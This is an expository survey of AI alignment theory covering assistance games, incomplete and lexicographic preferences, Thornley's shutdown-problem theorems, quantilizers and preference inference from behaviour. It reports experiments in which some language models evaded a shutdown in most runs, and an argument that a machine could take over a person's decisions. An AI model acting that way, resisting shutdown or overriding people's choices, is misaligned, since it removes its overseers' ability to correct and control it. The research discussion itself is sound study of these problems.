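Vendrov's defence requires a prior that includes the truth. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no prior over utility functions can include it, because people don't have utility functions. He relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure for ranking them. If Berlin is right, the machine is uncertain about which utility function its owner has but can't represent the possibility that she has none. Adding more utility functions to the prior wouldn't help, because each of them ranks every outcome.

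Spizzirri calls Russell's approach a structural improvement because the machine's target isn't fully fixed in advance. But the machine still optimizes against a fixed model of preferences, with uncertainty as one of its parameters. He thinks the main problem arises when a specification of values stops changing in response to the life it governs, and that a safe system would have to be able to revise the concepts it uses to understand values, as well as its estimates of those values. This is close to the complaint that instrumental reason takes ends as given, though Spizzirri argues from Hume and Berlin rather than the Frankfurt School.

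His argument is stronger against the theory of assistance games than against their use. He says that a system with several incommensurable goals must, when it acts, either weigh them implicitly, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person. But people with plural values face the same choice whenever they act, and most manage. An owner who can't rank a meadow against an orchard will still plant something, and a machine that models her as having a ranking may serve her fairly well. The model does the most harm when she would have refused any trade, because the machine will always assume that enough of something else would compensate her. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) therefore keeps the uncertainty but drops the assumption that every pair of options has a ranking.

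### Is it wrong to maximize the right thing?

Mathematically, the machine is a maximizer. People who agree on that still disagree about whether it is objectionable for a machine to maximize a target it has learned well.

A machine can maximize utility, in the technical sense, without producing as much as possible. If the owner wants 100 kilograms of vegetables a year and has no use for more, her utility function is flat above 100 kilograms, and a machine that maximizes it has no reason to grow more than that. It can finish its task, as Weber's engineer can finish his bridge. If the owner wants to be consulted, or wants parts of the field left to chance, a good enough utility function can include that too.

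However, uncertainty can remove the stopping point. Suppose the machine assigns a 99% probability to her wanting only 100 kilograms and a 1% probability to her always being glad of more. Beyond 100 kilograms, the weighted average of these two candidate goals still rises with every kilogram, without limit. Unless one of the goals includes a penalty for extra planting, the machine keeps planting, whereas a machine certain that she had enough would have no reason to. The average has an upper limit only if every goal with nonzero probability has one. The machine needs a broad prior to avoid ruling out her true goal, but a broad prior also makes a stopping point less likely.

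Russell sees nothing wrong with maximizing as long as the machine does it on people's behalf and keeps learning what they want. Yudkowsky would also accept it from a machine with the right utility function, but he objects that nobody knows how to build such a machine. Spizzirri thinks there is no right function to find. Even if the machine learned its owner's preferences perfectly, someone applying Horkheimer's critique would still object that the owner may want something bad, which the machine would then do well.

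## Could the machine be built not to maximize?

A designer could try to keep Russell's machine uncertain about human preferences without having it maximize. Researchers have proposed machines that leave some options unranked, give one consideration absolute priority, or accept less than the best option they can find.

### What a single number requires

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility when its preferences among gambles meet four conditions:

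- Completeness: of any two options, it prefers one or finds them exactly equally good.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing both options with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which one it prefers.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A machine whose preferences are not complete can leave some pairs of options unranked. If its preferences are not continuous, it can give one consideration such priority that no gain in another makes up for any loss in the first. In both cases, assigning each option a single number cannot represent all of the machine's preferences.

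### The assistance game as a signalling game

Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a safe machine needs both of these departures as well as uncertainty. They model the assistance game as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message, and the other has to act on it. In their example, a machine helps a shop employee handle requests for refunds:

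1. Chance draws the employee's utility function and the errors she will make.
2. She sends the machine a list of choices she has made between options such as refunding at once, refusing, or asking for the product back to inspect it.
3. The machine updates its beliefs about her utility function and looks for an option better than the one she had in mind.
4. It plays the off-switch game with that option: it carries the option out, leaves hers in place, or waits for her decision.

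The original off-switch game started with the machine's beliefs already in place, but here it has to form them from her choices.

Benavoli and colleagues first studied a machine that is still an ordinary maximizer, and their results match the earlier ones on uncertainty and deference. They checked these results by simulating 1,000 people who each sent 30 error-prone choices. A machine that kept only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Machines that tracked their uncertainty, even roughly, sometimes deferred.

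### What the machine does when it can't rank the options

The employee may care about two things that conflict. Suppose a refund scores 2 for the shop's finances and 8 for fairness to the customer, while a refusal scores 8 and 2. If she has to choose, she might weigh the two, but with slightly different weights each time. With a weight of 0.45 on money, the refund scores 5.3 and the refusal 4.7. With a weight of 0.55, those totals are reversed.

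She holds both values steadily and has made no mistake. But a machine that assumes a single utility function will interpret her reversals as errors. If it is also certain what that function is, it will stop deferring to her because she looks unreliable. Benavoli and colleagues think current methods for aligning language models have this flaw from the start, because the people who compare answers usually have to pick one and can't say that the two are incomparable.

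Their remedy is to let people say so, and to have the machine learn several utility functions. With two, it ranks one option above another only if the first scores higher on both. An option that scores 9 and 9 beats the refund, but neither the refund nor an option that scores 5 and 5 beats the other. In such cases the machine stays undecided and does not act. According to the paper, it will probably also defer more often, because several functions are harder to learn than one and leave it more uncertain.

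With this change, the paper recovers the result that deferring to someone who doesn't err is never "dominated", meaning that no alternative is better on every count. This result is weaker than it sounds, because when the machine's option and the employee's are incomparable, going ahead without her isn't dominated either. Safety then depends on a further rule that an undecided machine does nothing. That rule favours whatever was already going to happen, so if the default was a refusal, a customer with a fair claim gets no money.

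The paper's proposal can be read as a partial answer to the Frankfurt School's charge that instrumental reason puts unlike things on one scale, though the paper doesn't discuss the Frankfurt School. The machine never has to decide how much money a unit of fairness is worth, but it still turns fairness into a number.

### A command that outranks everything else

Benavoli and colleagues then add a shutdown command to the game. They want a machine that never resists when told to shut down, never shuts itself down otherwise, and values obedience in the same way whatever the task. They prove that under the last condition the machine's utility is a sum of two terms, one for shutting down or staying on and one for the task. The first term must depend on what the person commands, so a designer could give the machine a bonus for obeying.

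If the bonus for obeying a command is 15 and a finished task is worth 10, the machine obeys. But if ignoring the command would let it finish three tasks, worth 30, it ignores the command. However large a finite bonus is, enough tasks will outweigh it. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 8, so the machine could no longer tell good work from bad.

Their solution is a lexicographic utility, which keeps the two numbers separate and compares them in order, as a dictionary compares letters:

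| After a command to shut down | Obedience | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1 | 0 |
| Keep running and finish one task | 0 | 10 |
| Keep running and finish 1,000 tasks | 0 | 10,000 |

If the machine has been told to stop, it shuts down, because it considers the task only when options tie on obedience. When nobody has told it to stop, every option that keeps it running ties, and it chooses the one that does the task best. Mathematicians call such a ranking non-Archimedean because no amount of success at the task can add up to outweigh obedience.

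A machine can't easily learn this ranking from people's choices. If the examples don't record whether the person had asked for a shutdown, it learns whichever preference was more common, and then always avoids shutdown or always seeks it. The paper therefore suggests that designers build in the priority and let the machine learn only the task part. This is a step back from Russell's approach, in which machines learn objectives because people specify them badly. The paper's reply, in effect, is that "shut down when told" is unusually easy to specify. It acknowledges that other absolute rules are harder. For example, a machine that puts "do not kill" above everything might refuse to drive to get coffee, because any drive could kill someone.

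The same problem could affect shutdown itself. A real machine can never be perfectly sure that its shutdown will work. If it gives obedience absolute priority and compares probabilities of obeying, it will prefer 99.9999% to 99.9998% however much this sets back its task, and it might spend all its effort checking its own switch. It would no longer trade obedience for work, but it would be pursuing obedience without limit. Designers could prevent this by specifying what probability is high enough.

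The model also takes the command as given, so it doesn't cover a machine that keeps people from issuing one, which was Carey's worry about hard-coded obedience.

An owner might refuse even the smallest risk to an old oak, however many parking spaces she could gain. A lexicographic ranking can still represent that refusal by giving the oak absolute priority, but an ordinary utility function can't, because continuity rules it out. Horkheimer and Adorno complained that enlightenment cuts away whatever has no common measure. On that reading, this design preserves a little of it, but only what somebody has placed on a higher level. Things on the same level still share a scale.

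### Thornley's theorems

The shutdown model reworks results by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. His paper *The shutdown problem* (2024) is about designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is hard.

According to the first, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent has no objection to manipulating the button in itself.

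The second theorem implies that useful agents will usually have such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer within each length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent has complete preferences and finds 3 facts in a short life exactly as good as 3 in a long one, it must prefer 4 facts in a long life to 3 in a short one. Each short life can therefore be exactly as good as at most one long life, so the agent can be neutral about at most 6 pairs and has a preference about at least 30.

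The third theorem shows that an agent patient enough to prefer 101 facts in the second period to 50 in the first will also give up 50 facts in the first period to avoid shutdown before the second. This assumes the agent is indifferent between a period with no facts and no period at all. More patient agents are more useful, but they will also give up more to control the button.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting in the street but drops it when told to. A machine asked to stop learns that carrying on may do harm, as in an assistance game, and if it cares about people's wishes, it will not be indifferent to disobeying them. Thornley had already argued that nobody could currently verify that training had given a machine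 a general enough or strong enough aversion to manipulating the button. They therefore disagree partly about how much the machine has already learned about what people want.

Experiments haven't settled the question. Thorstad describes a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned thirteen language models that their next step would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models got around it in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling these three to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% and 2% for two of them but only to 72% for the third. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Benavoli and colleagues explain the original behaviour as utility maximization, but the later result suggests that unclear instructions played a large part.

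### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

Thornley's second and third theorems depend on completeness, so he proposes dropping it. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he would train agents to have preferences only between possible lives of the same length. An agent lacks a preference, in his sense, when it chooses at random. He compares this to someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint chocolate chip, but always takes mint chocolate chip over mint. No set of utilities fits this pattern, because pistachio would need the same utility as both mint and mint chocolate chip, whose utilities differ.

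In his main example, an agent cares only about paperclips and can spend one paperclip's worth of effort on resisting shutdown:

| | Shut down after one step | Shut down after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) |

An ordinary maximizer resists shutdown, because it expects 1.8 paperclips by resisting and only 1.2 by allowing it. Thornley's agent compares the options within each column. Allowing shutdown is better in both columns, and the agent has no preference between the columns, so it allows shutdown.

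The design works even though the agent's only goal is to make paperclips. Thornley considers this an advantage, because a simple condition on preferences should be easier to train than all of human values. Someone applying Horkheimer's critique would point out that the design is deliberately neutral about ends, since the agent lets people stop it but never evaluates whether paperclips are worth making.

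Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent still maximizes expected utility, but as if it couldn't affect its chances of shutdown. It can still invest, giving up $1 for its user now to earn $3 later. While it runs, it pursues its goal as hard as any other maximizer, so the design addresses the objection about limitless pursuit only where the agent would otherwise resist shutdown. Thornley also accepts that the agent might accidentally block the only off switch, if that were the most convenient site for a paperclip factory, so he recommends having several ways to shut it down.

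Thorstad thinks the design sacrifices too much performance. He discusses experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in simple games while staying neutral about how long the games last. In his version of the game, an agent has two moves but can gain three more by pressing a button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins. A neutral agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one, however many coins the long one offers. Cullen and colleagues' agents scored nearly perfectly for usefulness, but the score compares each agent only with the best possible result in a game of the same length.

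Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man who doesn't pay his taxes because he reasons that, whether or not he is in jail, he would be better off not having paid. Thornley had answered a similar objection in 2025, arguing that such reasoning is a mistake for someone who prefers one of the two situations, but that his agent has no preference between a short life and a long one. This answer shows that the agent isn't inconsistent, but its user still misses out on the coins.

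### Can an agent with gaps in its preferences be exploited?

The standard defence of maximizing is a family of coherence arguments. They try to show that an agent can suffer a sure loss by its own standards if it violates the conditions for expected utility. In the simplest case, which philosophers call a money pump, an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It will pay a little for each swap to the option it prefers, until its money runs out.

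Incomplete preferences allow a milder version. A machine planning a field might prefer a meadow with a pond to a plain meadow, but be unable to rank an orchard against either. If it starts with the pond and is offered an orchard instead, it may accept, since it has no preference between the two. It may then trade the orchard for a plain meadow for the same reason, and end up with a meadow it likes less than the one it started with. Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued along these lines. The worry for safety is that a capable machine would notice this danger and fill the gaps in its preferences by itself.

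The machine doesn't have to fall into the trap, because its preferences permit these swaps without requiring them. Thornley recommends resolute choice, making a plan and sticking to it. After giving up the pond for an orchard, the machine would refuse the plain meadow. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* sets out a formal choice rule that makes such agents immune to any money pump that would force a loss on them. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past options affect a present choice. Thornley replies that engineers only need such an agent to be possible.

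Another objection is that an agent that protects itself this way becomes a maximizer. In the example, it finishes with the pond or the orchard, as if it valued them equally. But offered only an orchard or a plain meadow, it would still choose at random, and an agent that valued the orchard as highly as the pond would not. So the gaps in its preferences remain outside the trap. They may shrink over many choices, though, since each option the agent turns down can rule out later ones.

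Incomplete preferences raise a problem even when nobody is offering trades. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, over a rich enough range of outcomes, they can't satisfy both independence and negative dominance. Under negative dominance, an agent doesn't prefer one gamble to another unless it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Both conditions sound reasonable, and the paper proposes giving up independence. Thornley's proofs likewise rely on negative dominance and only a weak form of independence. Dropping independence has its own risks, since Buchak's risk-averse rules drop it and can lead a machine to avoid free information as a result.

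Absolute priorities escape these arguments, because a lexicographic ranking is complete and transitive. Its weakness is its handling of tiny probabilities.

### Settling for good enough

A machine could also keep a single utility function but not choose the option that scores highest. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for searching until one finds a good enough option. If the owner of a field wants 100 kilograms of vegetables, a satisficing machine can plant one bed that should yield 110 and stop there, even if its utility function gives a higher score to 5,000. To meet the objection that instrumental reason pursues its measure without limit, a machine needs this ability to stop even when its estimate favours carrying on.

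But the rule doesn't require moderation. Ploughing up the whole field would also yield at least 100 kilograms, and so would building a second machine that maximizes vegetables. A satisficing machine may adopt either plan if it finds that one first.

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a more careful rule in 2016. Her "quantilizer" starts from a collection of ordinary actions, such as the plans human gardeners would make, with a probability for each. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. If q is 10%, a quantilizer considering 1,000 equally likely plans chooses one of the best 100. The utility function can be the machine's average over what people might want, so the rule still works when the machine is uncertain about their preferences.

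The rule guarantees that no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original collection, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of picking an ordinary plan at random. This holds even for harms that nobody thought to include in the utility function. If q is 0.1 and one ordinary plan in 10,000 poisons the well, the quantilizer poisons it with a probability of at most one in 1,000. A maximizer has no such limit, because the plan with the highest score might be the one that poisons the well.

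The protection weakens as the machine becomes more useful, since a smaller q selects better plans but allows more harm. It also weakens with repetition. In the worst case, 1,000 independent decisions that each carry a one-in-1,000 risk give a 63% chance of at least one poisoned well. A quantilizer also can't find a plan that no gardener would ever make, which rules out much of what people want from advanced machines.

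Quantilizers have remained mostly a theoretical idea, but developers of language models use related methods. One is to generate several answers and keep the one that scores highest. With n answers, no answer becomes more than n times as likely as before, which gives the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer. In RLHF, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward when a model moves away from its original behaviour. This penalty sets no firm limit, because a large enough reward can outweigh it.

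All these methods treat the starting behaviour as a standard of safety, so they do little about harms that are already common in it. If most gardeners spray too much pesticide, a machine that starts from their behaviour would probably do the same. Horkheimer thought that people in modern societies had stopped using reason to examine the ends of their ordinary conduct, so a critic who followed him would not accept that conduct as a safe place to start.

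## What must a machine assume to infer preferences from behaviour?

A machine has to find out what people want, whether it maximizes, settles for good enough or leaves some options unranked. Under Russell's third principle, it learns this from their behaviour. But what a person does depends on how she plans and chooses as well as on what she wants, so the machine can infer her preferences from her actions only if it assumes something about how preferences lead to actions. That assumption is its human model, and if the model is wrong, the machine can draw false conclusions from accurate observations.

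### From perfect choosers to noisy ones

Russell suggested inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that produces the most reward under a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give a machine a reward function it could use to behave well. They thought that a reward function is often a much shorter description of behaviour than a list of what to do in every situation.

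The procedure has four steps:

1. Record what the person does in each situation.
2. Choose a human model.
3. For each candidate reward function, use the human model to work out what someone with those preferences would do.
4. Keep the candidates whose predictions match the record.

Ng and Russell modelled the person as optimal, meaning that she always does what is best by her own reward function. Suppose a woman walks to work through the park, which takes 25 minutes, instead of along the road, which takes 20. If she chooses optimally, the park is worth at least five extra minutes to her, though it could equally be worth six or sixty. A reward function that gives every outcome zero also fits, because every route is then optimal. To choose among the reward functions that fit, Ng and Russell picked the one under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, but this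 doesn't show that it is the right one.

Optimality also can't cope with slips. If the woman takes the road one morning in ten, the only reward functions that make all her choices optimal are those that value the two routes equally, and they don't explain why she nearly always takes the park. Later researchers mostly replaced optimality with Boltzmann rationality, which the off-switch game also used. In its general form, the probability that a person takes action a in situation s is

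P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a and acts well afterwards, and the sum runs over all the actions open to her. The rationality parameter β sets how closely her choices follow her preferences. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she becomes more likely to take the best action. (This is the usual convention in the field, but in the off-switch game β stood for the amount of noise, so a larger β meant more mistakes.) *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes the formula as a common case of a rule that psychologists and econometricians have long used to model decisions.

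### The smoker

Suppose a machine observes a smoker who lights up on 80% of the occasions when she could. With only two options, the formula becomes

P(lights up) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

where Δ is the utility of lighting up minus the utility of not doing so. If the probability is 0.8, then e^(βΔ) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so βΔ = ln 4, or about 1.39.

The data determine the product βΔ, but not β and Δ separately. If the model of the human also allows for a bias, such as a craving that pushes her towards smoking without being part of what she wants, the data determine only the sum βΔ + c, where c is the strength of the bias.

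| Explanation | β | Δ | c | βΔ + c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference for smoking, erratic chooser | 0.139 | 10 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Weak preference for smoking, careful chooser | 2.77 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Preference for not smoking, strong craving | 1 | −2 | 3.39 | 1.39 |

All three explanations predict that she will light up 80% of the time, so another ten years of watching her would only make that figure more precise. But a helpful machine would keep her supplied with cigarettes if either of the first two explanations is right, and hide them if the third is.

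An experiment can narrow this down. Suppose someone charges her £1 per cigarette and she now lights up half the time. The sum has fallen from 1.39 to 0, so if a pound always matters equally to her, β is 1.39 per pound. This distinguishes an erratic chooser from a careful one but doesn't separate preference from craving, because it shows only that the two together are worth £1. She may value a cigarette at £1, or she may prefer by £1.50 not to smoke while a craving pushes her as hard as £2.50 would.

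### Why simplicity doesn't help

The smoker is a simple case of a general result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into a policy π, her behaviour in every possible situation. The planner contains all her skill, bias and confusion. They suppose that the machine already knows π perfectly, so further observation can't help, and ask which pairs (p, R) satisfy p(R) = π.

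Any reward function R is compatible with the observed policy π, because R can be paired with a planner that ignores it and outputs π regardless. Using an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever the machine then does, its loss under some reward function it can't rule out would be at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists often face too many explanations for the same data, and they usually favour the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations are absurd. Take a smoker who lights up after every meal and at no other time. Three of the simplest pairs are these:

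- She wants nothing. The reward is always zero, and the planner produces her behaviour anyway.
- She wants exactly what she does. The reward is 1 for whatever action she takes in each situation and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She wants to avoid everything she does. The reward is −1 for the action she takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

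The absurd pairs are provably about as short as any correct pair can be. Adding a little code that applies the planner to the reward function turns any correct pair into a program that generates her behaviour. So no correct pair can be much shorter than the shortest such program. Each absurd pair consists of that program plus a few lines.

The true explanation of a person's behaviour can be turned into a false one that fits equally well. If the sign of their reward function is reversed, and their planner is replaced with one that pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it receives, the two changes cancel out and the behaviour stays the same. The changes also add almost nothing to the length of the program that describes the person. A machine that relies only on behaviour and simplicity therefore can't distinguish a woman who loves her children and mostly acts on it from one who hates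 them and consistently fails to act on it.

The result depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation takes a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express operations such as reversing a sign briefly, as ordinary ones can. They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones. A sensible account of a person's biases must include details such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgments about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and even in the same person from day to day. Even if the conjecture about length is false, the true explanation is still no simpler than its sign-reversed double.

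Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without further premises. They call the missing premises normative assumptions, because these determine which preferences are likely and what counts as acting reasonably. People constantly infer each other's preferences and often agree, so they must share some normative assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone.

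### Letting the machine learn how people plan

Designers who distrust every fixed model of human behaviour could let the machine learn a model instead. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. A machine that attributed the missed deadline to a weakness for immediate rewards might decide that he enjoys writing late at night, and delete his draft so that he can do it again.

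Shah and colleagues tested the methods on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids, in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Of the twelve kinds of people, some planned perfectly and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Half the kinds also chose with Boltzmann noise. Each method inferred the rewards from the people's behaviour. Its score was the share of the maximum true reward that a good planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards.

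| Human model | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned from tasks where the rewards were known | 89.5% |
| Learned with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

The unaided learner was nearly useless at finding out what people wanted but the best at predicting what they would do. On new grids, it correctly predicted 72.4% of the perfect planner's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from a near-optimal planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead one to expect this combination of good prediction and poor inference. Developers commonly judge a model of people by its predictions, so they could wrongly conclude that a model like this one had learned what people want.

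The successful versions needed some help, though only a modest amount, and they assumed that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. Learning also lowered performance, because the neural network used in place of the planner was only approximate. For people who really did plan perfectly, a method that assumed this and calculated exactly achieved 98.1%, against about 87% to 89% for the learned models.

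### How wrong can the human model be?

No human model will be perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the inferred preferences. The machine may not detect either error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a wrong human model still yields a well-defined reward, but that reward may not be the person's own.

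Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this mathematically for three common human models: optimality, Boltzmann rationality, and a related model in which people seek reward but also randomize as much as they can. They found that the optimality model is not robust to any misspecification, but the Boltzmann model is robust to some. If only β is wrong, a machine using the Boltzmann model still ranks every course of action as the person would. It also identifies what would be best for her as long as she takes the best action in each situation more often than any other. The smoker with a craving violates this condition, since she most often does what she would rather not do.

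None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount rate, which sets how much less a person values a reward for coming later, because different reward functions can produce the same behaviour even when the human model is exactly right. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that these functions differ by amounts of reward attached to situations, and that researchers have to add a convention to choose among them.

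For example, suppose a reward function gives 900 for entering a room and −1,000 for leaving it one step later. If a person values a reward one step away at 0.90 of the same reward now, the visit is worth 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0, so these rewards never affect what she does. At 0.91, the visit is worth −10. If everything else she cares about is worth 1 or 2, the −10 outweighs it. So a machine that assumes 0.90 when the truth is 0.91 could settle on a reward function that explains everything she has done but, at 0.91, would make her avoid a room she doesn't mind.

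Skalse and Abate's later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the size of such errors on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all courses of action identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. The standard models do not guarantee an inferred reward within any distance below 0.5 of the true one, however small the error in the discount rate or in the assumed effects of the person's actions. Small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to distances close to 1. Part of the reason is that if someone hardly cares about an outcome, a reward function and its opposite predict nearly the same behaviour. The scale ignores how much the person cares, so it gives a reversed ranking the maximum distance even when she is nearly indifferent and the mistake might do her very little harm.

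These results are worst cases. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also found that a tiny error in the human model can lead to a huge error in the inferred reward, but their example required a person whose biases appeared at exactly the actions the machine had recorded, which they considered unlikely. They also proved a limit on the error for cases where an action that becomes less attractive as a reward grows never becomes more attractive again as the reward grows further. In those cases, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the human model, so a more accurate human model lowers the limit.

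Hong and colleagues tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The machine had to infer where the pad was from how people flew. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a machine that assumed they were expert pilots would misjudge where they were heading. As the researchers mixed more of the players' real behaviour into the machine's model of them, its estimate improved steadily, with no sign that a small modelling error caused a large mistake.

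Unlike the pad's position, people's preferences are not a single number. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues assume exactly one reward function fits the data best, which is seldom true, and measure error in a way that can treat opposite reward functions as close together. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that someone who relies on the guarantee when its conditions fail could get a disastrous inference without knowing it. Together, the results suggest that inference works well when designers already know roughly what kind of preference they are looking for, but has no general guarantee when they don't.

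A human model also has to specify whether the person is acting for the machine's benefit. Fisac and colleagues simulated a kitchen in which a robot had to infer which of four recipes a person was cooking. In one version, the person chose her actions partly to inform the robot, and the robot interpreted them that way. In the other, she acted as though the robot already knew the recipe. With the person's rationality parameter, β, at 5, the pair cooked the right dish 97% of the time in the first version and 46% in the second. With β at 1, the rates fell to 29% and 24%. Assuming a more rational human doesn't always help. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, a robot that ignores the possibility of teaching can complete the wrong shape however rational it takes the person to be.

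### Learners and biased users

The newest work replaces the noisy expert with more realistic models of people, but what the machine can infer still depends on which kind of person it assumes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell (2026), call the assumption of near-optimal behaviour "a big limitation". They consider people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers.

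If the machine assumes only that the viewer's choices become, on average, as good as always picking her favourite, it can learn her favourite by guessing that she will repeat her last choice. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, no method can guarantee learning how much she values everything else. If the machine instead assumes that she chooses with Boltzmann noise around estimates that approach the truth, it can recover all her rewards from how often she picks each genre, given β and a fixed total for the rewards.

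In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether a machine can detect that a user is biased. The user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, and the machine sees only her choices. Suppose an option succeeds 40% of the time, but she mistakes half of its failures for successes. To her it seems to succeed 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of the time, so she behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that with a constant bias of this kind, the machine can do no better than guess whether she is biased, however long it observes her.

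They also show that intervening can help reveal confirmation bias, where a person dismisses failures more readily the more confident she already is. If the machine makes her favoured option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives it up, while a sufficiently confident biased user carries on. The number of failures needed is finite, and the machine can calculate it in advance. The test can fail for constant biases, because a user who overlooks some successes but recognizes every failure responds to forced failures just as an unbiased user does. Whether watching alone could ever reveal confirmation bias is still an open question.

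A machine that could also see the outcomes would have an advantage over the one in these theorems, because it would detect when a user treated an option with a 40% chance of success as if it had a 70% chance. But to call this a bias, it would have to assume that she cares about success as the machine measures it and isn't choosing the option for some other reason. If the machine deliberately made her choices fail in order to understand her, it might also be doing something she doesn't want.

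*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts β during language model training to counter cognitive biases in people's feedback. Earlier methods varied β with the rater, the type of feedback or the difficulty of the question. This method varies it with each response, so that it doesn't discard answers from people who avoided the bias. Someone must still say which responses are biased.

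### Can better evidence settle it?

In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that machines should model how people's limitations affect what they do, since people don't always act rationally. He gives the example of the Go champion Lee Sedol, who played losing moves against the program AlphaGo although he obviously didn't want to lose. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that irrationality can even help a machine infer preferences. In one of their examples, a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards she prefers, so her path reveals nothing about her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she likes better. A machine that knows it is watching an optimist therefore learns more than it would from watching a rational person.

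The example depends on knowing that she is an optimist. In their survey *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) report that methods for identifying irrational agents often need restrictive assumptions and some prior knowledge of the agent. Modelling irrationality also carries a risk. Milli and colleagues argued that a machine should sometimes disobey a person who makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the "darker side" of that argument. A machine that believes someone pursues her own preferences badly can score higher by taking over her decisions altogether, and their mathematics has no term for her right to make them herself.

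Other kinds of evidence may narrow the possibilities. Psychologists can study how cravings affect choices, and biologists can study what nicotine does to the brain. The smoker can also say that she wants to stop, but speech is behaviour too, so the theorem covers it. If her planner reverses everything, she says the opposite of what she wants. To treat her words as a report of her wishes, the machine has to assume that people usually mean what they say. When she says she wants to stop and then lights up, it also has to assume which is the better guide to her wishes.

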